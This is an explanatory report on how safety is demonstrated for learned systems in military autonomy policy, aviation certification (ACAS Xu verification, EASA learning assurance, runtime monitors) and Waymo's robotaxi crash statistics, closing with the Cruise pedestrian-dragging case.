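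In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to become an "AI-first warfighting force", according to Shephard Media's *US pledges to become “AI-first warfighting force”*. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that he also ordered a policy requiring suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded with what the association calls unprecedented coercive actions.

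In April the US defence department revised its doctrine for choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the doctrine as envisioning future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This does not contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing present practice. But if humans move from choosing targets to monitoring, weapons that are now semi-autonomous will count as autonomous under the directive, and many more weapons will need senior review.

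On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. It gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised version appears to be public. The update's aim, as quoted in a statement from the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

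Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum to ask how the department would protect American troops and allies if a revision compressed testing or limited commanders' judgement over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he was also concerned about the compressed timetable for the rewrite. No draft had been published, so he could only object to what a revision might contain. His objections are still reasonable, because friendly troops are often the people closest to an unreliable weapon.

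Some barriers are probably unnecessary. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Clearer definitions could save a programme months of argument about whether it needs a senior review, without removing any tests.

Hegseth's order of 28 September on counter-drone systems shows what faster approval can look like. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. When testing indicates a low or manageable risk, officials will grant interim approval while the longer paperwork continues. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected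 copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department issued a corrected copy in November, so some of these details may have changed.

Delay should count as a risk, and counting it can also supply the missing pass mark. Suppose drones attack a base once a month, and 20% of the attacks kill someone. A new defence would halve that share, preventing one deadly attack every ten months on average. If a fault in its software would do about as much harm as a deadly attack, the defence is worth using as long as it causes fewer than one such fault every ten months. By the 3/n bound, testers could support that claim with 30 months of fault-free operation, or three months with ten systems. This is far less testing than a peacetime airliner would need, but it is still a meaningful test, and it must take place in conditions like those at the base.

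The rule against repeated reviews is riskier for learned components, because the same software can perform differently in a desert and a port, and a supplier may not regard routine retraining as a material change. The rule does save time when two services buy identical systems for similar places. A short test of each new version in each new place would remove much of the risk and take little time.

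Two days after signing that memo, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said (*Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, The Straits Times). A memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the command's start date. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists the memo's earlier deadlines, which cover guidance to the forces, robotics careers, talks with Congress about procurement powers, and the choice of a commander, but not testing. The current directive would apply to the new command as it does to the rest of the department, but to comply at the speed Hegseth wants, the command would need its own testers or a claim on those of the other services.

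## Civil aviation rules for machine learning

A military commander can accept a risk because the mission justifies it. Airline passengers cannot judge the software on board, so civil regulators judge it for them and must approve an aircraft before it carries passengers. The most severe failures must be extremely improbable. Civil aviation is therefore the hardest setting for a learned component, because its developer cannot use the first years of service to gather evidence and no affordable test campaign could supply enough.

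### How the hazard sets the evidence

Engineers classify each function on an aircraft by the worst effect its failure could have, then give its software a matching design assurance level, which determines how rigorous the development must be. For large airliners, the scale is:

| Worst effect of a failure | Assurance level | Highest acceptable frequency per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in a billion |
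| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 |
| Minor | D | 1 in 1,000 |
| None | E | No limit |

The frequencies apply to the function as a whole. Engineers rely on rigorous development for its software instead of calculating a failure rate. By the 3/n bound, testing alone could support a claim about a function whose failure would have minor effects, but not about one whose failure would be catastrophic.

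The level also depends on the aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) considers that level D may be enough on a small drone, even for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, encourages companies to start with drones and minor functions and work upwards. This is a sensible way to learn, but the top and bottom of the scale differ by a factor of a million, so a good record at level D is little evidence of safety at level A.

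### Learning assurance in Europe

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts applications by the role they leave to people. EASA (2026) describes four levels, shown here with hypothetical examples:

| Level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | Sorts camera images after a flight |
| 1 | Assists a person | Highlights the runway on the pilot's display |
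| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight | Steers towards the runway while the pilot supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention | Lands with no pilot on board |

These levels do not measure how dangerous a failure would be. A Level 1 display that highlights a taxiway instead of the runway could mislead a pilot in fog and cause a crash, so the function also needs a design assurance level. EASA wants more evidence as the risk and people's reliance on the system increase, and warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

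In its roadmap, the FAA rules out calling AI a co-pilot, because the term blurs the designer's responsibility and encourages pilots to expect human-like mistakes. EASA includes "collaboration" between humans and AI in its Level 2, but it also requires a clear human role.

EASA's main technical idea is *learning assurance*, which adds requirements on data, training and generalisation to the usual development process. Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* traces it to a joint study with Daedalean, a Swiss start-up. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down to the code and tests coming back up. EASA's version adds a second V in the middle, forming a W.

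For a network that finds a runway in camera images, the additional work would go roughly as follows:

1. Engineers specify the airports, weather and light in which the network must work, collect images, and check that these are correct, complete and representative.
2. They record how they designed and trained the network, then test it on images that played no part in training.
3. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's processor and test it again, because rounding can change its output, as Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight team found.
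4. They check the data and the finished function against the original requirements.

The process resembles AMLAS, the method for building safety cases, but it supports an approval system that already has detailed rules for everything around the network. EASA considers the main challenge to be generalisation, which means guaranteeing adequate performance on "unseen operational data" (Aviation Today, 2021).

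Statistics can provide such a guarantee under strict conditions. Let R be the network's true error rate and r its error rate on n test images. If the images are independent and come from the same conditions as those in use, and engineers fixed the network before they tested it, then

P(|r − R| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

To be 95% confident that the two rates differ by no more than ε, engineers need n = ln(40)/(2ε²) images, or about 18,000 for a difference of one percentage point and 1.8 million for a tenth of a point. A camera running at 30 frames a second could record 1.8 million frames in 17 hours, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so they would provide far fewer independent samples. The formula also doesn't account for distribution shift, so learning assurance still depends on someone's judgement that the images are representative.

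### What each set of rules leaves out

In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and data-driven systems, and the consultation lasted three months. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply this general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. In September 2026, EASA still described the first document as a proposal and did not include the second in its list of recent work.

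A separate draft concept paper covers reinforcement learning and Level 3, and EASA (2026) took comments on it until August. A concept paper explores what rules might require, so it does not yet give developers a route to approval.

The industry standard ARP6983/ED-324 comes from a joint committee that SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE created in 2019. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date, but it is unclear whether the committee met it. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists a separate analysis of the standard's gaps on reinforcement learning, due in June 2027, so the first edition is unlikely to cover that method adequately.

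The FAA distinguishes *learned AI*, which stays fixed in service, from *learning AI*, which keeps changing. Developers may retrain learned AI on data collected in service, but each new version must go through safety assurance. The FAA gives learning AI a lower priority and expects it to remain a research topic for more than three years.

| Document | Position in late 2026 | Learning it leaves out |
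|---|---|---|
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Level 3 and, apparently, reinforcement learning |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft from 2025, with publication planned for June 2026 | Reinforcement learning, at least in part |
| FAA roadmap | Plan from 2024, not a set of requirements | Systems that keep learning in service |

A collision-avoidance network trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen would thus count as learned AI in the United States, while in Europe it would have to wait for further guidance. Europe has a technical reason for caution. An assessor can inspect the fixed set of images and labels used in supervised learning, but in reinforcement learning the agent's own behaviour determines which situations it encounters, so the assessor must also examine the simulator and the reward.

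Neither regulator's plan suggests quick approval for critical functions. The FAA's roadmap estimated that shared methods for highly critical learned systems were three to five years away (2027 to 2029), and only with focused research. It gave no date for formal advisory circulars. *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024) reports that EASA expects fully autonomous airliners around 2050, while the FAA offers no forecast.

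### Forty-five networks in place of a table

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, is a learned function that looks almost ideal for certification, and researchers have spent nearly a decade on it. Its designers modelled each encounter between two aircraft as a sequence of decisions with uncertain outcomes, then computed the best action in each situation. The resulting table of scores took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers.

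The system has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they reach the same altitude, and the previous advice. It recommends one of five actions: a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second, or doing nothing because the aircraft is "clear of conflict".

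To save memory, researchers trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table, one for each combination of five previous actions and nine values of the time to equal altitude. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 nodes, and five outputs, for a total of 13,305 parameters. Together, the networks have about 600,000 parameters, which fit in under 3 megabytes.

*Reluplex* (2017) presents a method for proving what such a network can and cannot do. Each of the 300 hidden nodes adds up its inputs and either passes on the sum or, if the sum is negative, replaces it with zero. Once it is known which of the two each node does, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can find its largest and smallest outputs. But 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by adjusting nodes as it searches and by working out that many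 nodes cannot change state within the range of inputs being examined.

To prove a property, the researchers searched for an input that would violate it. If the search finished without finding one, the property held for every input in the range, including the infinitely many that nobody had tested. They checked ten properties:

| Property | Networks where it held | Failed | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
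| With a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | 0 | 0 |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| With a large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
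| Four other properties, each checked on one network | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The 35 failures turned out to be acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away, and the property was wrong to rule this out. The single failure in the fifth row was a real difference between a network and the table, which the researchers planned to correct by retraining.

These results go beyond anything testing could achieve, but Reluplex used rounded arithmetic to save time, and the Reluplex paper acknowledges that its checks on rounding errors did not guarantee a correct answer. A regulator would also have to decide how far to trust the verification tool.

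### From single pieces of advice to whole encounters

A network can give reasonable advice every second and still steer an aircraft into a collision, because each turn changes the situation that follows. Researchers therefore have to analyse the closed loop, as they did with TaxiNet. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports safety proofs for two simplified systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X. However, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that no one had proved that the 45 networks would always prevent a collision.

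Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to supply one. They made the task as easy as possible for the networks by assuming perfect sensors, instant turns, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. They defined failure as the aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally at the same altitude.

For every such failure, they calculated where the aircraft must have been a second earlier and whether the networks would have given the advice that led there. They repeated this until no earlier position remained or they reached the edge of the system's range, about 10 nautical miles. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. The first attempt divided the failures into 1,267,200 groups.

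The search usually found a collision within a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the same encounters without rounding, the original networks failed too. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the networks steered it back into danger. In another, the advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

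Bak and Tran proved that the version with rounded inputs was safe when its own aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 590 to 710 knots). Those speeds are faster than an airliner cruises, and few uncrewed aircraft could reach them. At 964 feet per second, the researchers found another collision.

Random simulation would probably have missed many of these cases. In encounters where the altitude difference was changing, batches of 1.5 million simulated runs produced 0.07 failures on average, so a batch had only about a 7% chance of finding any. The figure is not a collision rate for real traffic, because Bak and Tran's simulations drew evenly from all speeds and angles.

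The system may still be useful despite these failures. Developers usually judge collision avoidance by comparing near misses with and without it. If 100 encounters in a million would end in a near miss without the system and 10 do with it, most people would want it on board, even if it caused two of the 10. A regulator might accept the system, but would want to know about those two. Bak and Tran analysed the networks rather than the table, so it is unclear whether compression introduced all the faults or some were carried over from the table.

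### A landing aid has no such table

ACAS Xu is unusually easy to check because the table gives the intended output for every situation it covers. Engineers can produce as many training examples as they like, compute the correct answer to any test, and find where a network's output differs. The networks have only a few inputs, each with a physical meaning and a known range. With rounding, the networks also behave like a large table, which Bak and Tran suggest could make certification easier.

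None of this applies to a camera-based landing aid. Its input is an image with perhaps a million pixels, and no table lists the correct runway position for every image. As with TaxiNet, engineers can specify the output, for example that the estimated runway edges must be within 2 metres of their true position, but they cannot specify every image that could show a runway. A proof about the network would again cover only the images that the camera model used in the proof could produce.

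In its roadmap, the FAA separates AI that efficiently approximates a known calculation, as the ACAS Xu networks do, from AI that perceives its surroundings. It plans to study both, but success with the first would be weak evidence that the same methods work for the second.

### Collins Aerospace's flight test

Cofer of Collins Aerospace proposed accepting that a learned component may behave unexpectedly and using runtime assurance, an arrangement of monitors and backups, to keep that behavior from affecting the aircraft. Ideally, engineers would verify this arrangement with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about a design. A standard practice for uncrewed aircraft with "complex functions" already describes runtime assurance. Cofer and colleagues later flew a collision-avoidance network with runtime assurance and published the test in 2022.

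Collision avoidance suits this approach because a monitor can calculate the danger directly. If r is the intruder's position relative to the aircraft and v its relative velocity, the two will be closest after

t = −(r · v)/|v|²

seconds, at a distance of |r + vt|. Suppose the intruder is 3,000 metres ahead and 150 metres to one side, and the aircraft approach each other at 100 metres per second. They will pass 150 metres apart in 30 seconds. A monitor that requires 300 metres could override the network immediately and turn away. The program needs only a few lines of code, which engineers can trace and test in the ordinary way.

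Collins engineers used a verification tool called Marabou to examine a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. The network always turned away from an aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but it failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. A monitor like the one in the example would catch this error without having to identify its cause.

A flight test can show that the switch from network to backup works with real delays and real aircraft, but it cannot establish a failure rate close to the low rates required for critical functions. The monitor also needs an accurate position for the intruder aircraft. If the sensor reports no aircraft, neither the network nor the monitor will react.

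For the landing aid, a monitor could compare the camera's estimate with a satellite position and a map of the runway. Suppose the network gives a dangerously wrong position once in 1,000 approaches and the monitor misses one in 100,000 of those errors. If the two fail independently, a dangerous error gets through once in 100 million approaches. Engineers could then support their claim about the network with 3,000 clean approaches and use conventional methods for the rest. Independence is more plausible here than for two networks that share a camera, since fog does not affect satellite signals. But if an enemy or a criminal jammed those signals at an airfield, the pilot would lose the monitor at the time the camera was most needed.

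The FAA asks why a backup that can guarantee safety is not the primary system. For the landing aid, the answer is that the backup is to abandon the approach and climb away, which is normally safe, but an aircraft that always did this would never land. If the monitor triggered the backup on one in 20 approaches in rain, airlines would probably stop using the system.

### What regulators have certified

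Neither EASA's September 2026 account nor the FAA's roadmap identifies a certified learned function on board an aircraft, at any level of criticality. EASA says people are exploring the use of such functions to assist aircrew, and the FAA wrote in 2024 that it was reviewing many applications. Regulators do not always publicise minor approvals, so a low-criticality function may have been certified without much notice. This is less likely for a function whose failure could be catastrophic, because its developer would need methods that both regulators are still working out.

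The FAA's closest example is ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. The FAA's roadmap describes the system's risk models as a product of machine learning. This uses the term loosely, because the designers calculated the table from a model of encounters, and the aircraft carries it in a fixed form that engineers can inspect. In April 2026, Reliable Robotics completed flights with the ACAS X algorithm to help the FAA finalise its standards for uncrewed aircraft (Military Aerospace, *Reliable Robotics completes FAA contract for detect-and-avoid data collection flights*, 2026), but these flights are not evidence for the 45 networks.

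*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), a US government report, still finds it uncertain how to certify such applications with confidence. However, the research it covers ended in September 2024.

### Adapt, confine or avoid

The Air Current describes an "intense debate" behind the aviation industry's public enthusiasm for AI. Those who want to adapt existing standards can cite the FAA's first principle, which is to use current rules wherever they are adequate. Adapting standards keeps the discipline that made flying safe and spares companies a second approval system. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes EASA's proposal as new requirements rather than an adaptation, but learning assurance still fits around the usual process.

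A standard can specify how to collect data and train a network without showing that the result is safe enough for level A. Decades of service have given engineers good reason to trust the conventional process, but a developer who follows ARP6983 will have no such record to cite. Some researchers therefore want much stronger evidence. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* holds that network approximations cannot be certified for aircraft unless engineers can exhaustively verify them as safe. This requirement would currently admit small networks like those in ACAS Xu, once engineers had corrected their faults, and exclude nearly all camera-based perception.

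Confining learned components behind monitors looks more promising for the near future and is compatible with adapted standards. Engineers could develop the network to level C or D and the monitor to level A. The FAA would still want to know whether the monitor's model is right and how far the backup can be trusted. Those questions have reasonable answers for altitude limits and for collisions with aircraft that the sensors have already found, but they are much harder to answer for an obstacle that only the learned component can detect.

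The case for avoiding learning in critical functions is strongest where a conventional method already works. Airliners have landed automatically for decades by following radio beams. ACAS Xu needed networks mainly because its table was too large for older computers, and fitting more memory could well be cheaper than certifying 45 networks. But radio beams require equipment that many airfields lack. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives perception in poor visibility as a problem that conventional engineering cannot readily solve. In such conditions, keeping a learned aid out of the cockpit could also lead to deaths, if the aid would have warned a pilot about to land in the wrong place. A developer could test that benefit first with a display that only advises the pilot, provided pilots could still land safely when the display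 was wrong.

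## Driverless cars and evidence from public roads

Aviation regulators want evidence that an aircraft is safe before it carries passengers. Developers of driverless taxis opened their services to the public with evidence far short of proof and gathered most of it afterwards. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. No aircraft, vessel or army vehicle with a learned component has a public record of comparable length.

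### How the services opened

In the United States, no federal agency approves driving software in advance. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate and press for a recall if it suspects a defect. Some states, including California, also require permits. Developers were therefore largely free to decide how much evidence was enough. They could not prove a low fatality rate, so they limited the harm a failure could do.

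One limit was the operating domain. Waymo's cars keep to urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and none of the cities in Waymo's safety figures gets much snow. The company also expanded in stages, launching to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by IIHS, the US insurers' road safety institute. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo had over 4,000 cars in 15 US cities by September 2026.

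Starting with a small fleet makes sense when the failure rate is unknown. A hundred cars that each drive 40,000 miles a year cover 4 million miles. At the average American fatality rate, they would cause about 0.04 deaths a year, and even at ten times that rate they would cause fewer than one every two years. At the higher rate, 4,000 cars would cause about 17 deaths a year, so the evidence of safety has to improve as the fleet grows.

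When a Waymo car encounters a confusing situation, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, it can request information from a remote worker. The worker answers a question or suggests a path, while the software keeps driving. Waymo also has a safety case, an argument that the service is free of unreasonable risk, and checks each new software release against acceptance criteria, though outsiders know more about this method than about the evidence.

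### Learned parts and engineered checks

In a typical driverless car, some neural networks handle perception and others predict where each road user will go over the next few seconds. For a pedestrian at the kerb, the prediction might be a 90% chance of waiting and a 10% chance of stepping out. A planner, which may be partly learned, then chooses a path that allows for both.

Engineered software can check that path before the car follows it. At 30 mph, a car that starts braking after half a second and slows at 6 m/s² needs about 22 metres to stop. A simple monitor could brake whenever lidar measured a solid object in the lane within that distance, whether or not a network had labelled it. Developers also duplicate brakes, steering and computers, and write fallback manoeuvres, such as stopping or pulling over, for when something goes wrong.

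These checks cover physical collisions much better than traffic law. If a school bus is stopped at the roadside with its lights flashing, the lane next to it may be empty, so a distance monitor would not flag a car for driving past, even where the law requires the car to stop.

### RAND's calculation

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Their human benchmark was 32,719 deaths in 2013 over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Applying the 3/n bound to miles instead of hours gives

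n = 2.996/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) = 275 million miles.

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* stresses that the roughly 275 million miles of test driving must be free of failures. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

In 2016, no developer had driven nearly far enough to show that its cars were as safe as human drivers. In a RAND statement that Fortune (2016) quotes, Paddock said no developer had driven more than about 1.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance supports only a claim of fewer than 230 deaths per 100 million miles, over 200 times the human rate. She added that even 10 million miles would be too few to draw statistical conclusions about safety. This was slightly too pessimistic, because human driving results in about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and a fleet that drove 3.9 million miles without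 injuring anyone could claim a lower rate. But a car only as safe as a human driver would be very unlikely to drive that far without an injury.

Waymo said in 2026 that it was driving over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, its total passed 275 million miles in early July and reached about 360 million by the start of December.

That does not settle the question, because RAND's figure applies only if there are no fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles waiting at a light, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the human benchmark includes deaths regardless of blame, so a fair comparison must include this one. With one fatal crash, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and with two, to about 580 million.

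The comparison also puts Waymo at a disadvantage in one respect. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. RAND's benchmark uses the first rate, while a fleet's record uses the second because it counts every crash involving one of the fleet's cars. The difference matters because American police reports list an average of 1.8 vehicles per crash.

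Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes. Estimating its fatality rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths. At the fatality rate of human drivers, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, or more than 40 years of driving at 4 million miles a week. The mileage can support claims about injuries, which are far more common than deaths.

### The comparison with human drivers

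In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) report crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles, the latest peer-reviewed rates that Waymo cites. They took Waymo's crash data from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. For the human benchmark, they used police records and state mileage estimates for passenger vehicles on the same types of road in the same areas. They sorted the crashes into eleven types.

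The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer crashes with injuries (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). Waymo also had 85% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, but it had so few of these that the confidence interval was wide (39% to 99%).

On its website, Waymo applies the same methods to the 271.3 million miles, but these newer figures have not themselves been peer reviewed. The counts in the table follow from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes. The ranges account for chance variation in Waymo's count but treat the benchmark as exact.

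| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large. The remaining doubt is about the benchmark, which Waymo adjusts in two ways. It gives more weight to human crash rates in the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense districts tend to have more crashes. It also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to the police, so it divides the reported number by 0.68. If every human injury crash had been reported, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to 2.56 per million miles, and the reduction would still be 74%, down from 82%.

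IIHS separately analyzed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicate reports, then judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads across all companies met that standard. Waymo's cars had 64 of these reportable crashes while operating without a driver, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. Allowing only for chance, the reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%.

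The two analyses give different results for individual cities. Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco (90%) and its smallest in Los Angeles (65%). IIHS counted police-reportable crashes of all kinds and found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco against 71% in Los Angeles, and a 4% increase in Austin, where it had little data. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in what counts as reportable may explain the low San Francisco figure. The analyses also cover different periods and outcomes. The overall result is much better supported than any ranking of cities.

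The types of crash are more informative than the total. These are Waymo's figures for crashes with any reported injury:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | 97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 12 | 68 | 82% |
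| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 23 | 55 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 8 | 43 | 82% |

Rear-end crashes make up 17% of human drivers' crashes but nearly half of Waymo's. In most of these, another driver probably ran into a Waymo, because IIHS found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. That could be bad luck, or Waymo's cars could be braking when the drivers behind don't expect it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for every company that files federal reports. The comparison doesn't require mileage data, so it can include companies that keep theirs private, but it can't show whether any company's cars crash less often than human drivers.

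### Objections and replies

The average driver is an easy benchmark to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and many old cars. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies, persuasively, that such braking roughly halves rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes, so it could explain a reduction of only perhaps 12%.

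*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so it is only partly independent.

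Comparing Waymo's cars with sober, attentive drivers would be a harder test, but Waymo says nobody knows how many miles such people drive. Still, the company's injury crash rate is less than a fifth of the benchmark. Careful drivers would need to be nearly six times safer than average to match it, which is unlikely because other people cause many of the crashes careful drivers are in.

Waymo also drives on roads that are easier than the national average. The local benchmark accounts for much of this by comparing Waymo with people driving in the same districts and excluding motorways for both. It does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. It also cannot support a claim about Minneapolis in January, where the cars would face a distribution shift and the human benchmark would change too.

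The pooled figures cover many versions of the software. Waymo replies that studies of other safety technology also pool versions, and that recent driving dominates the total. This is partly right, since about 100 million of the miles date from the first half of 2026. A large fleet also makes it possible to check each version quickly. In one week of 4 million miles, human drivers would have about 15 crashes with injuries and Waymo about three, so a serious deterioration would soon be obvious. The same check takes months for serious injuries. A month on one version with no serious-injury crashes would support a claim of fewer than 0.17 such crashes per million miles, only slightly below the human rate of 0.21. A claim about deaths would need more than 15 months on unchanged software.

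Waymo's cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to be injured in a crash. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. Waymo points out that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy in its cars with or without a passenger. The reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%, so empty seats cannot explain much of the result. Empty miles matter more for the risk each trip poses to other people. If half of all Waymo's miles were empty, it would have about 1.3 injury crashes for every million miles driven with a passenger.

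Waymo supplies the mileage, and its own researchers led the main study. Inventing the results would be difficult because federal law requires the crash reports and Waymo lets anyone download the data behind its comparison. IIHS reached a similar conclusion with its own coding, but it relied on mileage that Waymo provides voluntarily. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the federal system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

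Finally, the safety record reflects the performance of the software and the remote workers together. This is a fair way to measure the service, because passengers need the whole service to be safe. But the record would not apply to a vehicle that had to operate without a radio link.

### The Cruise crash

Phil Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Infobae that overall safety figures can be used for public relations and to play down unusual cases. The best-known such case involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors.

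On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but also hit her, and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm hired to investigate, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and lost track of the woman.

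Pulling over after a minor side impact is a sensible rule, because a car that stops in a traffic lane may cause another crash. Here the perception error made the car follow that rule when any movement was dangerous. The filters on the X-62A have the same weakness, since they can select an unsafe backup manoeuvre if their information is wrong. An attentive human driver might not have avoided the collision, but would have known that somebody had been hit and would probably have checked before moving.

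A crash rate does not reflect this difference, because the collision counts as one serious crash whether the car stays still afterwards or drags the victim. Cruise had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. By Waymo's San Francisco benchmark, human drivers would have about two serious crashes over that distance, so this crash alone would give a statistician no cause for alarm.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Officials also accused Cruise of failing to tell them about the dragging. The company recalled its 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. In 2024 it admitted to submitting a false report to NHTSA and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December. Every crash rate calculated from company filings depends on accurate reports. Cruise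 misdescribed a crash that was already public, and a company could more easily hide one that nobody had filmed.

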